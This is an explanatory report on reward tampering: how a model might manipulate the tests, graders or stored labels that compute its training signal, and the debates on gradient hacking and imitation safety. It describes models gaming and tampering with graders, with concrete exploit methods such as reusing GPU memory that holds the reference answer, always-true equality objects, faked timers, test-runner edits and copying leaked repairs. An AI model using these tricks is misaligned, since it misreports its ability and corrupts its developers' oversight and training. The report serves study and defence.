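# Reward tampering: whether a trained model can manipulate the computation of its own training signal

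## How a training signal is computed and what counts as tampering with it

Reward tampering occurs when a machine-learning model interferes with the process that computes its own training signal. This signal is a number, either a loss or a reward, that a training program uses to work out how to change the model. The physical process that produces this number may involve a script that runs tests, a person who clicks on a rating, or a file that holds the right answer. If the model's outputs can alter that process, the number can improve without the model getting better at the task its designers intended.

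The idea of reward tampering is older than today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions will physically replace the thing that implements it.

### The machinery of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each run of the function, called a forward pass, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again.

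A loss is a number that measures how bad an output was. The usual loss for text, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes this list by working backwards from the loss through the intermediate results of the forward pass. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

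In self-supervised learning, the data supply the correct token: the program hides the next word of an existing text and scores the model's prediction of it. Reinforcement learning has no correct answer to copy. The model makes an attempt at a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, write out a simple version of this update, the policy gradient, which in its standard form is

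new weights = old weights + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the output the model produced in it, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that output, r is the reward and α is a small step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the output more probable, and r scales the step, reversing it if r is negative. Practical systems usually subtract an average reward from r first, so that an output becomes more probable only if it scores above average. The model doesn't need to see r. The formula doesn't depend on how r was produced, so a reward of 1 from a broken test script changes the weights as much as a reward of 1 for software that works.

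When no program can grade a task, developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's feedback and then scores outputs for them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns, from how to achieve it. In this report, "grader" means any program, model or person that does the scoring.

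### One training step in order

Reinforcement learning for coding agents shows all the stages of computing a training signal. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds practice tasks for its models from real bugs on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each bug, the pipeline takes a change that developers accepted, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its state before the repair. It then puts everything in a container, an isolated software environment where the model can work. A script in the container runs the tests and reports pass or fail, and this result is the reward. The pipeline also checks that the script fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code.

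The table shows how a step on this kind of task runs. The last column lists what a model could in principle reach if nobody had taken precautions.

| Stage | What happens | What the model could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The model reads the bug report and, as it works, the results of its own commands | Not the opening prompt, but much of what it reads afterwards |
| Output | The model runs commands, edits files and submits a repair | All of it |
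| Storage | Software saves the edited files and a log of the commands | The files, and the log too if it sits in the container |
| Grade | The script runs the tests on the edited code | Test files, test settings and any library the tests load |
| Comparison | The training program turns pass or fail into a number and sets it against the scores of other attempts | The file or memory that holds the result, if the model can write there |
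| Weight update | Backpropagation yields a gradient and the program changes the weights | Normally nothing, short of breaking into another machine |

Leike and colleagues drew up a similar list for systems with a reward model. A model might interfere with the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations it takes as input, its code, or the machine register that holds the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that any task specification has a physical form, whether a program on a computer or preferences in somebody's head.

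Training setups vary widely in how much of this computation is exposed to the model. Self-supervised training goes through the same stages, but the label is the next word of an existing text, and a model that only outputs probabilities has no tools for editing that text. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) considered the feedback in many uses of reinforcement learning at the time to be secure for a similar reason. Simulators kept the reward separate from the simulated world, and robots often worked in a different place from the computers that calculated their rewards. This separation is weaker for coding agents, because an agent that can edit a program can often edit the program's tests too.

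### Tampering and gaming

Leike and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean getting more reward than the designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. They divide it into two types. In reward gaming, the model exploits a reward function that gives high reward to something undesirable. In reward tampering, the model interferes with the process that computes the reward.

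Krakovna and colleagues describe a standard case of gaming in a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The scoring program worked correctly, but the designers had chosen a poor measure to reward. Leike and colleagues use Super Mario World as an example of tampering. A bug lets a player execute arbitrary code through moves inside the game, so an agent could in theory use it to give itself a higher score. In 2018 they called such examples "somewhat contrived".

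Kumar and colleagues express the same division as two assumptions that standard reinforcement learning makes about feedback. It assumes that feedback is accurate, meaning that it represents what the designers want, and secure, meaning that it arrives as they supplied it. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, while tampering exploits insecure feedback. A better reward function therefore removes an opportunity for gaming but doesn't protect against a model that can overwrite it. Leike and colleagues say developers may have to strengthen the integrity of the software, the hardware and the feedback to guard against tampering.

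*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) also excludes gaming from tampering, and it divides tampering into three kinds. Its central term is the implemented reward function, the program that actually turns information about the world into a reward, as distinct from the one the designers intended. In the first kind, the model changes that program or its output. Some authors call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brains through electrodes and forgot to eat and sleep. In feedback tampering, the model influences the people or the data from which the reward function is learning. In input tampering, the model leaves the function alone and feeds it false information about the world.

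*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, and concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. Under this scheme, a simulated robot that exploits a physics bug to slide along the ground is an environment failure, whereas Leike and colleagues' scheme counts it as gaming because the bug doesn't change how the reward is calculated.

### Where the line falls in code

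Suppose a visible test calls a function with the inputs 3 and 5 and expects 8. A model that writes "if the inputs are 3 and 5, return 8" has gamed the test without tampering with it. The test checked too little, but it ran as its author wrote it. The model would be tampering if it rewrote the test runner, the program that executes the tests and reports the results, to always report a pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a real technique of this sort, a configuration file that turns failing tests into passing ones at the reporting stage.

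The Qwen Team count fitting code to the tests separately from changing the tests or the machinery that runs them. An automated review of one model's attempts found code fitted to the visible tests in 30% of them, changes to the test machinery or its settings in 8.25%, and changes to the tests or their expected results in 3.69%. These figures count suspicious conduct, some of it innocent. Attempts with altered test machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The team take this as a sign that their earlier hardening of the environment had reduced the advantage of such changes. The model may also have made these changes mostly on bugs it could not fix.

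Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. In Python, an object can define its own method, `__eq__`, for deciding whether it equals something else. If a model returns an object whose `__eq__` always returns `True`, a test that compares the result with the correct value passes, whatever the result is. This suggests gaming, because the model has edited neither the tests nor the test runner. But it also resembles tampering, because the comparison is part of the grading and the model's code now determines its outcome.

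Everitt and colleagues define tampering in terms of the designers' assumptions. Designers rely, explicitly or not, on certain conditions under which the implemented reward function matches the intended one. A model tampers if it influences the implemented reward function by making one of those conditions fail. Using the always-equal object is therefore tampering if the designers assumed that the comparison would stay under the grader's control, but gaming if they assumed only that the test files and the runner would stay untouched. The code and the reward are identical in both cases. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary description of the situation, the possible actions and the rewards is therefore not enough to determine whether tampering has occurred. For this reason, their formal model designates one part of the world as the reward function and lets actions change it.

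The same dependence appears in a more ordinary example from the Qwen Team's records. An agent repairing a web browser planned to add a marker that would skip certain tests on versions of a software library that lacked a feature the tests needed. Human maintainers do this routinely, but it changes which tests run and therefore what the grade measures. Whether it counts as tampering depends on whether the designers had left the choice of tests to the agent.

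Designers seldom write such assumptions down, and Krakovna and colleagues think many never occur to them. When people are the graders, the distinction between earning reward and tampering with it can disappear. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic system that learns from its users' satisfaction. It can earn high reward by giving useful directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach, and they see no clear distinction between serving the users' preferences and influencing them.

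### Reach and reinforcement

For tampering to become a lasting part of a model's behaviour, the model must be able to reach the process that computes its training signal, and training must reinforce tampering with it. Uesato and colleagues call these conditions capability and incentive. Incentive here means that more tampering scores better under the training method or objective, not that the model wants anything.

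Either condition can hold without the other. A model may have full access to the test files in its container, but editing them earns nothing if the grader runs a fresh copy kept elsewhere. In another setup, changing a single value in the training program's memory would produce the maximum reward, but no output of the model can change that value.

Some feedback mechanisms are easier for an agent to reach than others. Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world, REALab, in which the positions of movable blocks store the reward, so an agent can corrupt its feedback by pushing them. When they placed the blocks too far from the objects the agent had to collect, it never explored enough to learn that tampering was possible, so training had no tampering to reinforce. They expect tampering to be more likely when the task requires handling the same things that the feedback depends on, when a single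 action can have large effects, and when the agent is more capable. They say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback mechanism working, but they can measure the gap between the value the grader wrote and the value the agent read.

### Training and testing

Tampering with a score has different consequences in training and in testing. During training, the score is used to update the model's weights, so a tampering attempt that raises the reward becomes more likely in the future. In a test, the score is only reported, and the weights don't change. A test can therefore show ability, meaning that the model found a way to reach the grader, and disposition, meaning how often it did so under those conditions. It doesn't establish whether training would reinforce the behaviour, since the grader used in training may be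 better protected.

A test also doesn't show where the disposition came from. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from cheating at a task a user sets in the prompt. Diagnosing the first requires knowing what the model was trained on. The second can arise without the first. For instance, training a model on documents about reward hacking can induce such cheating. Most of the best-known cases are of the second kind, including the models that exploited bugs in scoring code, described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

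*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. In tasks held out from training, the models then rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1% of attempts. The earlier training had evidently produced this disposition, but no update had rewarded the rewriting itself. To observe the effect of rewarding it, an experiment has to use the altered score in the weight update and then check whether tampering becomes more frequent.

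## Stored outputs and leaked answers

A grader can't compare an output with an answer until both are stored where it can read them. When a language model trains on text, the network's last layer writes a score for every possible token into GPU memory. The correct tokens are stored elsewhere in the same memory as vocabulary indices, and the loss function reads both to compare them. This can happen a fraction of a millisecond after the scores are written, or days later if the outputs are saved to disk for a separate program to grade.

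This arrangement leaves two ways to get a better score without doing the task. Something can change the stored output or answer before the comparison, or the answer can leak and the model can copy it instead of working it out. Copying is closer to gaming because it leaves the grader's values unchanged, but it breaks the designers' assumption that the answer stays hidden.

### What either route does to the loss

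The training program turns the scores z into probabilities p, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_c, where c is the token marked correct. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is simple:

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

Here y_i is 1 for the token marked correct and 0 for every other token. To get the gradient for a weight, backpropagation multiplies each error by the weight's effect on that token's score and sums the results. The absolute values of the errors sum to 2(1 − p_c), so the gradient approaches zero along with the loss as p_c approaches 1.

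| Case | Probability on the token marked correct | Loss | Summed size of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses badly | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| The same guess, but the stored label now names the model's favourite token | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| The model copies a leaked answer | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

In the second row, the model still gives the true next word a probability of 0.01. In the third row, it predicts the word correctly, but only while the leak lasts. In both cases, the training program records a good score and nearly stops changing the weights, although the model has learned nothing about text.

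Overwriting the final loss figure alone would falsify the training log but leave the update unchanged, because the errors depend only on the stored probabilities and the label. In reinforcement learning, however, a falsified reward does change the update. The updates don't fade until every attempt earns the same reward, because subtracting the average then leaves zero.

### Flipping bits

A network has no instruction for writing into memory that belongs to another part of the program. Rowhammer is the standard example of how hardware can break that kind of separation. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows, and a bit there flips if enough charge leaks away before the next routine refresh. A program can alter data it has no permission to write by reading its own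 data very fast.

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* uses the term "postdiction" for guessing the next word of an existing text, because the answer is fixed before the model guesses. The essay argues that this kind of training gives the model no incentive to change the world so that its guess comes true. It mentions Rowhammer as an exception, since a model might be able to alter the stored answer through the hardware. Whether training would reinforce a bit flip that happened to make a guess correct depends on how the training program computes its gradient.

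The practical obstacles are severe. Rowhammer requires control over which memory addresses the machine reads and how often. In a standard network, the surrounding program multiplies the same matrices in the same order whatever numbers they contain, so changing the weights has hardly any effect on either. Networks that send different tokens through different sub-networks are a partial exception. The attack would also have to flip a useful bit among billions.

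### The case for hacking the computer instead

A 2023 forum post, *Gradient hacking via actual hacking*, argued that leaks deserve more attention than they had received. It started from a worry described in the earlier post *Gradient hacking*, that a trained model could hide a goal of its own and deliberately act so that gradient descent changes the model in a particular way. Doing this through the mathematics of training alone looks hard. The AI company Conjecture tried to build toy examples by hand and failed, as it reported in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023).

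The 2023 post uses a thought experiment to propose a shortcut. Alien scientists train a captive human to complete sentences in their language, and after each mistake they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. One instructor carelessly leaves the answer card in view. The captive reads it, answers almost perfectly and avoids nearly all further surgery, without understanding anything about the surgery.

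For a network, the answer card would be a side channel, a side effect of the computation, such as its timing, that reveals information the designers meant to hide. A model that learned the expected token this way could make its loss arbitrarily small and so halt its own training. According to the post, the model would need to roughly understand gradient descent and be able to find a flaw, and it might have to do everything within a single forward pass unless it found a way to carry information between passes. As a test case, the post links to nanoGPT, a short teaching program for training language models, and asks how confident readers are that neither it nor PyTorch, the large library it runs on, contains a bug the model could exploit.

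One commenter was fairly confident that because nanoGPT consists of simple operations on tensors (arrays of numbers), it "looks pretty safe" from bugs that give the model access to outside memory when its tensors take particular values. This seems right. PyTorch certainly has bugs, but this kind of tampering would require one that the numbers inside a network can trigger.

A more ordinary leak is more likely in this kind of program. Training software usually has the network predict every next token of a passage at once, so the answer for one position is the input at the next. A mask stops each position from using input from later ones. If a programmer gets the mask wrong, the network learns to copy the next token, without any hacking or hidden goal, and the loss drops sharply.

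The commenters found more openings in the software around the network. One described a user who prints a file of saved weights in a terminal program with a known security flaw. To exploit the flaw, the model would need exact control over hundreds of consecutive bytes of its own weights, which is far-fetched. The post's author replied that large training runs probably pass outputs through complicated logging and analysis software, and that a model can influence its outputs much more easily than its weights' exact bits. The commenter agreed that a superhuman hacker in control of its own outputs would defeat any insecure program that processed them. The commenter added that if developers let the model run code, running it would hardly count as a hack, because they intended the model to do so.

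Another commenter called the scheme overkill, because a model that had taken over the computer could fake the training logs. The author replied that a modest flaw might let a model read the answers without letting it take over the machine. Later cases support this reply, since the leaks that models have actually used did not require control of the machine. The single-forward-pass restriction also does not apply to a model that writes and runs code, because its program can execute millions of operations and save files for later.

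### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

The clearest case of an answer leaking through memory comes from February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI built to write fast GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 operations written in PyTorch. For each one, an evaluation program runs the PyTorch reference and the new kernel on the same inputs, checks that the results match within a tolerance, and measures the speedup.

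The system searched over programs. Several existing language models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed four kernels at a time. The evaluation program tested them, and the next prompt included up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The score guided the search but was not a training signal, because no model's weights changed.

Lange and colleagues reported a median speedup of 1.34 times across all tasks and speedups of up to 381 times on particular operations. Outsiders then failed to reproduce the company's figures. A Twitter user, main_horse, helped test the kernels and identify the cause, and Sakana revised its paper to admit that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. In a public statement quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer"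 Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company instead wrote "a number of cases" and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. According to the same article, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because kernels were reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run, so it had seen this type of cheating before the launch but still missed an instance of it.

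Sakana's admission doesn't explain the mechanism, but two other accounts of KernelBench do. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published a few days before Sakana's paper, METR described a result from its own agents that was far too fast. METR believed that the kernel's output had landed in the memory that held the reference solution. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, lists kernels that do nothing and reuse memory among the common cheats. The details vary with the evaluation program, but the fault can work like this:

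1. The evaluation program runs the reference, and PyTorch puts the result in a block of GPU memory.
2. The program keeps a copy for the comparison and releases the original block. PyTorch holds on to the block for quick reuse and doesn't erase it.
3. The new kernel requests an output block of the same size with the command `torch.empty`, which doesn't clear old contents, and receives the block that still holds the reference's answer.
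4. The kernel computes nothing and returns the block. The comparison finds the right answer, and the timer shows almost no time spent.

This can happen without a model understanding the evaluation program. A kernel that never writes its output because of an ordinary bug would pass the check and look extremely fast. In a search like Sakana's, it would then appear in the next prompt as the best example so far, which would encourage the language models to imitate it.

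### How the evaluation was repaired

Sakana said it had made its checking and timing code more robust. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a replacement benchmark, which tests each kernel with varied inputs and initial states and measures running time in several ways. Language models screen proposed kernels for errors before they run. On 200 KernelBench tasks, the revised system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 once the team excluded flawed tasks.

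That drop doesn't measure the effect of the memory exploit alone, because the team also excluded tasks for other reasons, such as a wasteful reference program or an output that barely depended on the input. In one excluded task, the kernel skipped a calculation whose result is always 1 and ran about 124 times faster than the reference. It gamed a badly chosen task without exploiting the grader's memory.

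Varying the inputs doesn't close the memory leak by itself either, because if the reference runs first on each new input, the answer it leaves in memory is the right one for that input. Running the new kernel before the reference closes the leak, and so does filling the free memory with junk before the kernel runs. The Stanford developers also recommend checking whether a kernel's runtime is physically possible. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in a common 16-bit format takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so any kernel that appears to finish in less than about 0.138 milliseconds hasn't done the work. The developers warn that new exploits keep appearing after they patch the known ones.

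### The same faults in training

Scores from a search can later become training data. Sakana released an archive of about 30,000 kernels and suggested using it for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains on it without checking would be training a model on kernels that may have passed because of the leak. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive only for comparison but still reviewed the kernels. For each of 59 problems, the review rejected any kernel that gamed the task and moved on to the next fastest.

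Other projects have used kernel scores directly as rewards, and there cheating did affect the training signal. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model in reinforcement learning began to write code that saved its results under the input's memory address and returned them when that address came up again. It also moved work to a parallel GPU queue that the timer didn't wait for. The model in *Kevin* (2025) copied the PyTorch reference, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on the reference when the kernel failed. Both tricks used the reference program in place of a stored answer. The developers responded by giving zero reward to any kernel that contained certain telltale commands. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six such tricks from its own training runs, including kernels that the model defined but never called.

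The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common offence, found in 6.4% of submissions, was calculating at lower precision than the task required, which is gaming. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions so that they reported false times, which is tampering because it changes a value the grader relies on. In 1.6% of submissions, the code saved the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during the timed run. These rates are for submissions to a benchmark with known defences, so they are weak evidence of how often the same tricks would succeed in a less careful training run. Some developers now build such checks into the training environment from the start, as *Dr. Kernel* does.

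### Which systems have this access

A network that only predicts the next token has almost no access to stored outputs or answers unless a programming error, such as a broken mask, exposes them. Logging software could in principle give a model more access, but only if the model produced outputs that exploited a flaw in that software. The 2023 discussion contains no example of a language model doing this.

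A model has much greater access when its output is a program. Generated GPU code is the extreme case, because it often runs in the same process as the grader and uses the same pool of memory. Coding agents usually work with files instead of shared memory, but answers leak there too. At the AI company Poolside, a model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the jump to task containers that still held the project's full version history, where an agent can look for the accepted repair. The jump didn't appear on other benchmarks, so the leak clearly inflated the test score, whether or not it also earned reward in training.

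Faults of this kind are common in the tasks that agents practise on. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through a command line. Frontier models given only the task description could cheat the grader on 323 of them, or 16%. That count covers every kind of weak grader, not just leaked answers. They point out that the same weaknesses corrupt the reward when developers train models on such tasks. Developers can block access to the answers and the grader by keeping both on a machine that the agent's code can't reach.

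## Which kinds of tampering the weight update reinforces

A model that can access its grader or labels will learn to tamper with them only if the weight update makes tampering more likely. That depends on how the training program converts a score into a change in weights. Self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning do this differently, so tampering that could come to dominate a model's behavior under reinforcement learning may not be reinforced under self-supervised learning.

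### Two ways to use a score

Backpropagation follows only the operations in the training program. None of these operations computes the label from the network's output, so backpropagation treats the label as a constant. If the network's activity changed the stored label through a hardware fault such as Rowhammer, the recorded loss might fall, but the gradient would not include the network's effect on the label.

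Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), put this in symbols after a commenter objected that the gradient would surely favour Rowhammer if it improved the loss. Let θ be the weights, f(θ) the loss the program is meant to compute, and F(θ) the loss the machine records. The two losses are equal unless running the network corrupts something. Backpropagation calculates ∇f, not ∇F, so the updates won't necessarily move the weights towards values that minimise F.

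In the previous section's table of losses, changing the stored label to the model's most probable token cut the loss from 4.61 to 0.11. If a fault makes that change with probability q, the average recorded loss is 4.61 − 4.5q, so weights that raised q by 0.01 would lower it by 0.045. But backpropagation computes an ordinary gradient for whichever label is in memory. That gradient has no term for the effect of the weights on q, so the update does not push q upwards.

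Numerical differentiation would instead change one weight at a time slightly, rerun the whole program and measure how much the recorded loss changed. Its gradient would therefore be that of F, including any effects of hardware faults. Byrnes mentions this method mainly for contrast, because a network with a million weights would need 1,000,001 runs for a single gradient.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning does use backpropagation, but only to find out how to make an output more probable. The reward then multiplies the result. The method rests on an identity:

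∇(average reward) = average of r · ∇ log π(a | s)

The right-hand side contains the reward r but no derivative of r. This is the method's great practical advantage because, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, it lets developers train language models on non-differentiable criteria for whole texts. It also exposes the update to tampering, since a given reward has the same effect on it whatever produced that reward.

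Developers can introduce some of this exposure into self-supervised learning when they choose between trained networks. A developer who trains twenty networks and keeps the one with the lowest recorded loss is selecting on F by trial and error, and would favour a network that happened to corrupt its labels. But choosing among twenty candidates is a very weak search compared with thousands of weight updates.

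### A worked example

Suppose a coding model can do one of two things on a task. Honest work earns 0.6 on average, and editing the test runner earns 1.0. The model tampers with probability p, which depends on d, the difference between its score (or logit) for tampering and its score for honest work:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When the model tampers, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to d is 1 − p, and the reward multiplies it by 1.0. When the model works honestly, the derivative is −p, and the reward multiplies it by 0.6. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives the average push on d:

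p(1 − p) · 1.0 − (1 − p)p · 0.6 = 0.4p(1 − p)

Subtracting an average reward from both outcomes doesn't change this, because the 0.4 is the extra reward for tampering and p(1 − p) depends only on how often the model tries each option.

| Probability of tampering, p | Average push on d | Updates until the model tampers half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.0001 | 0.00004 | About 25,000 |
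| 0.01 | 0.004 | About 270 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | About 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Already there |

The last column assumes a step size of 1 and updates that always follow the average push. Real updates use a limited sample of attempts, which may not include rare behaviour. If a model tampers once in a million attempts and the training run contains 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the run includes no tampering. In that case, there is no tampering for the updates to reinforce, however large the reward would have been.

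A single case of tampering can have a large effect on the weight update. Suppose the program compares ten attempts at the same task, and the one that tampers earns 1 while the others earn 0.6 each. The average is 0.64, so the tampering attempt scores 0.36 above average and each honest attempt scores 0.04 below it.

The size of the extra reward also depends on how hard the task is. The push would be zero for every p if honest work always earned 1.0, and p(1 − p), two and a half times as strong as in the table, if honest work always failed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the practice of reinforcement learning, describes the same effect in a case of gaming. A model that couldn't yet solve its mathematics problems also earned reward for putting its answer in the required format, and its format score rose to the maximum while its accuracy stayed near zero. Tasks that are too hard for a model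 are therefore a good place to look for tampering, because an attempt that succeeds in tampering with the grader may be the only one that earns any reward.

### What the model happens to try

A model doesn't always learn to exploit a known flaw in its grader, because it may not try the exploit during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group found it harder than expected to get Qwen 3 models to hack through reinforcement learning, and suspects that these models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models did so much more readily when the group trained them on examples of hacking.

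The worked example leaves out this kind of generalisation because it gives tampering its own logit. A real network uses the same weights for many tasks, so reinforcing one trick can raise the probability of a related trick that the model has never tried. This means p can rise during training even if it starts near zero.

Similarly, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris think many current models don't learn certain hacks that would have earned reward because they never try them during training (*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, 2025). They also point out that the effect of tampering depends on where in the computation a model interferes. A model trying to raise the reward number in the log files might edit only the logs, which has no effect on the weights if the training program takes its reward from somewhere else. If the model instead raises the number by passing more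 tests, training reinforces what it did.

### Effects inside and outside the algorithm

Byrnes concluded that developers who want a safe predictor should use backpropagation instead of trial and error. If a network happened to find a way to flip a useful bit, trial and error would keep it and improve it, while Byrnes thought backpropagation would be just as likely to drop it as to keep it. A bit flip might also corrupt the gradient, but backpropagation wouldn't then search for variations that corrupted it more reliably.

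Once a bit flip makes the stored label match the token the network rates most likely, the update hardly changes the weights, including those that triggered the flip. Backpropagation would therefore be slow to remove a way of flipping bits that worked on every example, though it wouldn't optimise for a better one.

Byrnes generalised the point by distinguishing two kinds of processing. Every step of a running program has consequences within the algorithm, which would be the same if the computer were sealed off from the world. A step can also have consequences in the outside world, such as heat or a flipped bit. Processing is "within-universe" if no step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated outside consequences, and "4th-wall-breaking" otherwise. The anticipation needn't be a conscious prediction, so a physical robot's processing counts as 4th-wall-breaking when it repeats a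 movement because that movement earned reward.

Outside effects therefore matter only if they help explain why the network takes a step. A butterfly's wings may help cause a distant tornado, but the tornado doesn't explain why the butterfly flapped them. Byrnes hoped that outside effects would likewise not explain what a network does if it only guesses existing text. Such a network gains nothing by starting to consider those effects, so there is no small first step for gradient descent to reinforce.

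Byrnes didn't regard this as a proof. Some people believe they live in a simulation and occasionally try to influence whoever is running it, so a mind can start aiming at an outer world it has never observed. A predictor might also simulate such a person in detail, and the simulated person might try to break out. Byrnes was only mildly optimistic that developers could deal with these cases.

### Hubinger's objection

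Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the absence of an incentive doesn't determine what a network will do. Many different networks fit the same training data, and training produces one of them. Hubinger expected deception mainly because a deceptive model may be a simple solution, not because training would select for it. Such a model could try to affect the world even though no update had rewarded it for doing so.

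Byrnes answered that two explanations of a weight's value can both be true. A weight may have its value because the best-scoring network happens to have that value, and also because it is part of a strategy that exploits a hardware fault. Simplicity might explain how the strategy got into the network, but the network would still be acting to produce outside effects.

That answer clarifies the terms but doesn't meet the objection. Hubinger argued that if simplicity can produce such a network, the lack of an incentive no longer rules it out. Byrnes then disputed that the network would be simpler. A robot that can't plan in the real world does badly at its task, so training will give it that ability even if this makes it more complex. But a text predictor that never plans for real-world effects can score just as well as one that does, and Byrnes expected the one that never plans to be simpler.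 Byrnes acknowledged that this might be wrong if planning requires almost nothing beyond abilities that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies, and Hubinger replied that this was essentially the objection.

Language models have since learned to write competent plans by predicting text, because people write plans. The ability to plan therefore does come with prediction, but this doesn't settle the narrower question in the exchange, which was whether a network would use that ability to choose its own processing steps for their effects on the machine. For example, a network can represent a burglar's plan accurately without carrying it out.

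### Cohen and Hutter on imitation

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives a more detailed argument on Byrnes's side, about networks trained to imitate people. It answers, among others, a 2008 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that the part that decides has accurate prediction as its goal. He concluded that this part would try to seize control of the world's resources, since controlling them helps with most goals.

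Their reply concerns what this part, which they call the subagent, would believe about its own actions. They compare two possible beliefs:

- In Model N, an action changes the computation that produces the prediction, and its effects end when the computation ends.
- In Model M, an action also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, and effects can spread from there.

Both models fit everything in the subagent's experience as long as no side effect of the computation has visibly reached the outside world. Model N is simpler, so the subagent will rely on it and have no reason to look for hardware faults. The first exploit would therefore have to happen by accident, and engineers work hard to make such accidents rare.

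Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than the extensive knowledge of Earth, including its computers, that an imitator of people must already have. Knowledge of Earth as it is covers only the actions that the subagent really takes. To choose between actions, the subagent must also work out what would follow from the ones it doesn't take. That requires a rule for inserting each possible action into the state of one particular computer, which can't be derived from physics alone.

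This argument is persuasive for a network that has only predicted fixed text, but its central premise fails under other kinds of training. A coding agent in reinforcement learning runs commands and reads the results, so it has seen its outputs affect things outside the network many times, and Model N no longer fits its experience. Cohen and Hutter don't claim otherwise, and they contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious danger.

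Their claim about simplicity is also hard to check, because they don't measure how much more complex Model M is. Developers now teach language models to describe themselves as AI systems running on computers, which may supply much of the missing link. The argument doesn't cover an ordinary leak either. A network can copy the next token through a broken mask without any beliefs about Earth, because the leak is inside the computation that Model N describes.

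Cohen and Hutter also consider a hidden subagent that imitates people during training to protect its own goal from updates. Such a network must contain machinery that does the imitating, so the subagent's only useful job during training is to approve that machinery's output. They say something as inert as a rock could do this equally well, and they expect gradient descent to replace the subagent with something constant or reuse its weights for better predictions. They also doubt that the subagent could stop this, because choosing whether to approve gives it almost no control over a gradient with a huge number of components.

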